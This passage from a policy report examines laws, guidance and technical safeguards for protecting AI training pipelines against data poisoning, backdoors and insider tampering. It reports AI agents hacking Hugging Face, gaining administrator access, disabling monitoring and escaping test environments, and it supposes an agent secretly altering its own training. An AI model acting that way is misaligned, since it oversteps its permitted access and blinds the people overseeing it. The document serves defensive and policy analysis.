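The scope of the security requirements also suggests that the drafters were thinking of theft. According to METR's (2025) summary, the requirements apply only to models at least as capable as some openly downloadable model. A thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one anyone can download, but a saboteur can still do plenty of harm by tampering with such a model, because customers will use the developer's own copy.

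The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. The Commission's powers to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus expanded the office's role. After only four months of enforcement, it is too early to say how strictly the Commission will apply the duties.

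### California's reporting law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. The Act, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Each of these large developers must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". The developer must then follow its framework. But the law sets no minimum standard, so a company can limit its obligations by promising less.

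SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Unauthorised modification of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovers a backdoor in its leading model before anybody is hurt therefore has no duty to report it. The law's whistleblower protections use a wider definition, which also covers damage to property.

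When a model deceives its developer to get around controls, the deception can be reportable even if no one is injured, as long as it materially increases a catastrophic risk. This could cover an AI agent that secretly alters its own training.

Only the Attorney General can sue under these provisions, and only against large developers, for up to $1 million per violation. Smaller developers of such models must also report incidents, but the penalties section does not mention them. Incident reports are confidential, and the state will not start publishing anonymised summaries until 2027, so the public cannot yet tell whether anyone has reported tampering.

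In the first prominent test of the threshold, California did not consider the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face reportable, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his stronger bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November 2026 on two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. He is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside the company, and that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80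 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Critics say SB 53 requires too little. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls it a disclosure of intentions and notes that SB 1047 would have required audits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions.

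*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the approach. It argues that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may soon be wrong, so a government should first collect evidence about the risks and then write better rules. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The argument is reasonable in general, but the approach works poorly for sabotage, because the state will receive little evidence about altered weights if somebody has to be hurt before it receives any.

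California may widen the law. OpenAI has asked the state to require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Varona (2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*) reports that the state published recommendations on 18 November for legislation that would include security standards and ongoing oversight of developers.

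### Advice that nobody enforces

The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand. No one enforces this advice, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only encourages government agencies, defence companies and infrastructure operators to read it.

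Under the guidance, an organisation should sign each dataset when it arrives and store every later change as a new entry signed by the person who made it. Before a training run, software should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the run and audit the whole database.

Some of the agencies' advice now looks weak. They suggest adding clean examples to outnumber the poisoned ones, but five months later Souly and colleagues found that the success of an attack depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. The agencies also treat a sudden change in performance as a sign of an attack, and a gradual one as a sign that the world has changed since training. But a backdoor may not change performance until someone uses the trigger.

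The UK government also has a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which names data poisoning as a risk that ordinary software does not have. The government wants the code to become the basis of a global standard. Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security* (2025) lists the code's duties, which include keeping an inventory of assets, protecting confidential training data and weights, and planning how to recover from attacks specific to AI.

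### Fixing the dataset

A sensible first step in securing a training pipeline is to give each dataset a version number and a hash. This stops people from changing stored data unnoticed and gives later safeguards a fixed version to protect.

Suppose a developer finishes a dataset on Monday, and software computes its hash and stores it on a separate system. The dataset already contains 250 undetected poisoned web pages that a crawler collected a month earlier. On Tuesday an intruder changes one label.

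| Day | Contents of the dataset | Hash | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Approved labels and 250 poisoned pages | A | The developer records A |
| Tuesday | One label changed, 250 poisoned pages | B | B does not match A, so the run does not start |
| Wednesday | Monday's copy restored, with its 250 poisoned pages | A | The hash matches, and the model trains on the poison |

The check worked correctly on both days, but it shows only that the data has not changed since Monday. The poison was already there on Monday, and finding it requires the detection methods described earlier.

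The hash needs to be stored separately from the data, because an intruder who can edit both can replace the recorded hash with one that matches the altered data. Honest corrections also produce a new hash, so the developer needs a way to approve them. Comparing hashes checks only the stored file. At ByteDance, former colleagues say, the altered code was in the software that loads the data, which could feed a model corrupted examples even when the file was intact.

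Hashing training data takes very little computing time. Four trillion tokens at four bytes each take up 16 terabytes. One processor core hashing a gigabyte a second would need about four and a half hours, and a hundred cores would need under three minutes if the disks could keep up. Storing an extra copy costs roughly $320 a month at a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte.

Web crawls are especially hard to protect because, as the NSA guidance points out, a crawled page has no original version to compare with. The guidance suggests accepting a picture and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. That would also discard most of what makes the web useful for training, since much good material appears only once.

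### Signing code and models

A digital signature, unlike a hash, shows who approved a file, so a developer can use one to reject software or a checkpoint from the wrong source.

For software, the best-known scheme is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). The first of its three build levels requires a package to come with a provenance record describing the source code it was built from and how it was built. The second requires a hosted build service to sign that record. The third also requires the service to isolate each build, so that the person running it cannot forge the record.

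In December 2022, somebody uploaded a malicious package to Python's public software library under the same name as a component of PyTorch, which many developers use to train models. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's daily test version on Linux could get this package, which copied passwords and keys from their machines. Checking the package's hash or source against the expected one would have exposed it.

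The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which also maintains SLSA, publishes a free tool for signing models. It computes the hash of every file in a model and signs the list. A developer could use it whenever a job resumes from a checkpoint. If 512 machines divided the larger Apertus model's 1.2-terabyte checkpoint between them, each would hash only about 2.3 gigabytes. Changing the build process and keeping the signing keys safe would take more work.

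A trusted person can sign something harmful. In 2024 a contributor who had spent about two years gaining the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a compression package found in most versions of Linux, signed and released a version with a backdoor. An engineer at Microsoft found the backdoor because logging in to his computer had become about half a second slower. A developer can also correctly sign a model without knowing that it has a backdoor, because a signature does not verify how the model behaves.

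### Limiting who can change what

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its work requires. It limits how much an intruder can do with a stolen password and stops insiders from reaching other teams' work. Wang could not have deleted the games department's files if his old account had been closed or limited to read-only access.

It also widens the American access offence, because under *Van Buren* an employee may commit the offence by opening a folder that the company has closed to them.

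The main drawback of least privilege is delay, because researchers who could otherwise copy and adapt any run have to wait for someone to approve each request. A company can reduce the delay by letting people copy most things but allowing only a few to change the originals. Least privilege offers little protection against people whose jobs require broad access, such as Michael Thomas, who managed his employer's whole network.

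Two-person approval deals with some of these people. A change to shared code, settings or tests takes effect only after a second person approves it. The highest of SLSA's separate levels for source code requires this kind of review. Two-person approval would stop a lone insider who openly edits the shared data-loading code, and it may catch honest mistakes such as the Apertus team's doubled learning rate.

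If a team makes 100 shared changes a week and each review takes 20 minutes, reviewing takes about 33 hours a week, or $4,000 at $120 an hour. Most of the expense is probably the interruption to reviewers' other work. Review can also fail, because tired reviewers approve changes they haven't read, two people can conspire, and a well-disguised harmful line looks like an ordinary bug. If an AI agent writes the change and another copy of the same model reviews it, both may miss the same fault. Approval also doesn't cover a researcher's private copy of the code, unless the developer lets only approved versions run on the main cluster.

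### Logs and isolated machines

Logs make interference easier to prove and may discourage it, but they do not stop it. To be useful, they must be protected from the people whose actions they record. One method is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that deleting or altering an old entry breaks the chain. The developer can also send the latest hash to an outside company each day so that nobody can rebuild the chain undetected.

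A developer should log commands and file changes as well as logins, since login records alone were not enough at ByteDance. This takes storage and staff time, and employees may reasonably object to being monitored so closely. European data-protection law also limits such monitoring.

A log contains only the events that reach it. In October 2026, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Logging software should therefore run somewhere that neither the agent nor the engineer controls.

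Isolation means separating the training machines from the internet, other customers and the programs that a model writes during reinforcement learning. It protects a run from outside intruders and from other projects on a shared supercomputer. The NSA guidance also recommends secure enclaves, which are areas of a processor that other software on the machine cannot read or change.

Isolation can be expensive. If a developer reserves 512 processors and uses them only 80% of the time, the idle fifth costs about $184,000 a month at $2.50 per processor-hour. Engineers also have to bring in each software update through a controlled route. Isolation does not stop insiders, who already work inside the barrier, or poisoned data, which enters with the rest of the dataset. The barrier may also have holes, as OpenAI and Anthropic discovered in 2026 when their models got out of test environments that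 were supposed to be closed.

### Checking suppliers

A developer that buys data or starts from someone else's model relies on the supplier's safeguards as well as its own. The NSA guidance advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that the supplier's data and models are free from known compromised data. It also recommends that publishers of web datasets attach hashes and regularly revisit the listed pages, which would catch most cases where someone buys an expired domain and replaces its images.

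A certificate that covers only "known" poisoning gives limited protection, because an honest supplier may have missed the poison and a dishonest one will sign anyway. A buyer can test a sample, but if 300 of 100,000 conversations contain a trigger, a random sample of 100 has only about a 26% chance of including even one, and the reviewer still has to recognise it. Checking suppliers works best against carelessness and against sellers with no track record.

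The agencies' guidance goes further with crawled web data, recommending that organisations without the resources to check it avoid using it until some system for establishing trust exists. This is sensible for a hospital training a narrow model on its own records, but it would leave a small company building a general language model with almost nothing to train on.

### Whether duties work better than punishment

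The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should often place the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. For most interference with training, that is the developer. It can close an old account in minutes, while the police may need a year to find out who used it. A duty to secure training also applies without proof of intent, indirectly covers attackers abroad and prevents some honest errors. Because many of the people harmed by a poisoned model are its users, a developer without such a duty may spend too little on protecting them.

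Small developers would pay a larger share of their revenue. Suppose the safeguards cost $500,000 a year, mostly in salaries. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company just large enough to face SB 53's main duties, and 10% for one with revenue of $5 million. An expensive rule could push customers towards the largest companies, where one successful attack would affect more people.

California avoids this problem by exempting small companies from most of SB 53, but a small company's poisoned medical model can still injure patients. Regulating by use, as the EU does, fits the danger better. The EU set lower maximum fines for small businesses, and White & Case says the Omnibus eased other requirements for some of them. A regulator could also ask every developer for the cheapest safeguards, such as hashes and closed accounts, and require isolated machines only where a bad model could do serious harm.

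Another objection is that duties blame the victim, like fining a shop for being burgled. A developer that expects a penalty whenever it admits to an attack will be tempted to keep quiet, as companies already do to protect their reputations. This is a good reason not to punish a developer merely because somebody poisoned its model, but a weaker reason not to punish one that ignored basic precautions while selling the model to hospitals, or one that hid the attack from them. In California's suit against OpenAI, the alleged victims are people other than the developer, so the comparison with a burgled shop does not fit.

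Developers' duties probably work better than punishment against outsiders and careless suppliers, whom courts rarely reach and simple checks often stop. They are least effective against a trusted engineer with a legitimate reason to edit the code, for whom the threat of prison or dismissal matters more. Duties and punishment also support each other, because a prosecutor with reliable logs and a written record of who could approve a change is much more likely to prove the case.

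### Contracts with staff, data vendors and cloud providers

Contracts can fill gaps left by regulators and prosecutors. ByteDance lost its tort claim against its former intern but won 500,000 yuan for breach of contract.

An employment contract, or a policy that it refers to, can say which datasets and settings each role may change, require accurate descriptions of changes and forbid the use of colleagues' accounts. An employee who has signed it will struggle to argue, as Thomas did, that the job included permission to do the damage. But breaching a written rule may not be enough for the American access offence, so the contract should supplement technical barriers. It must also allow whistleblowing. SB 53 bars developers of the largest models from using a contract to stop staff who manage serious safety risks from reporting a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General,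 a federal authority or a manager who can act on it.

A data vendor can promise in its contract that its labels are accurate and contain no hidden triggers, and agree to sign each delivery and record who wrote each label. The developer should also ask for the right to inspect those records, and for the vendor to impose the same terms on its subcontractors. These terms would turn the NSA's voluntary certificate into a promise that a court can enforce. The EU's AI Act will make some of this compulsory. Once its high-risk rules apply, it will require the maker of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with most suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access that the maker needs.

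Contracts with vendors are weakest on compensation, because vendors commonly limit their liability to the fees paid over a year. If a developer paid $200,000 for labels in a year and has to spend $5 million on retraining, that limit covers 4% of the loss. The developer can ask for a higher limit, for insurance, or for a fixed payment agreed in advance, which would avoid a dispute over the size of the loss. But American courts refuse to enforce a fixed sum that is a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of the loss, and a small vendor may go bankrupt before paying.

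Under cloud providers' standard terms, the provider usually secures the buildings, machines and basic software, and the customer secures its own accounts, data and code. If the service fails, the customer typically gets a credit on its bill, which does not pay for a ruined run. A large customer can negotiate for more, such as prompt notice of any intrusion, login records kept for a year, the right to approve access to its machines by the provider's staff, and the right to have a suspect chip preserved. A developer that rents a few machines generally has to accept the standard terms, but it can still keep copies of its checkpoints and logs with a second provider, so that someone who steals one password cannot destroy both the run and the evidence.
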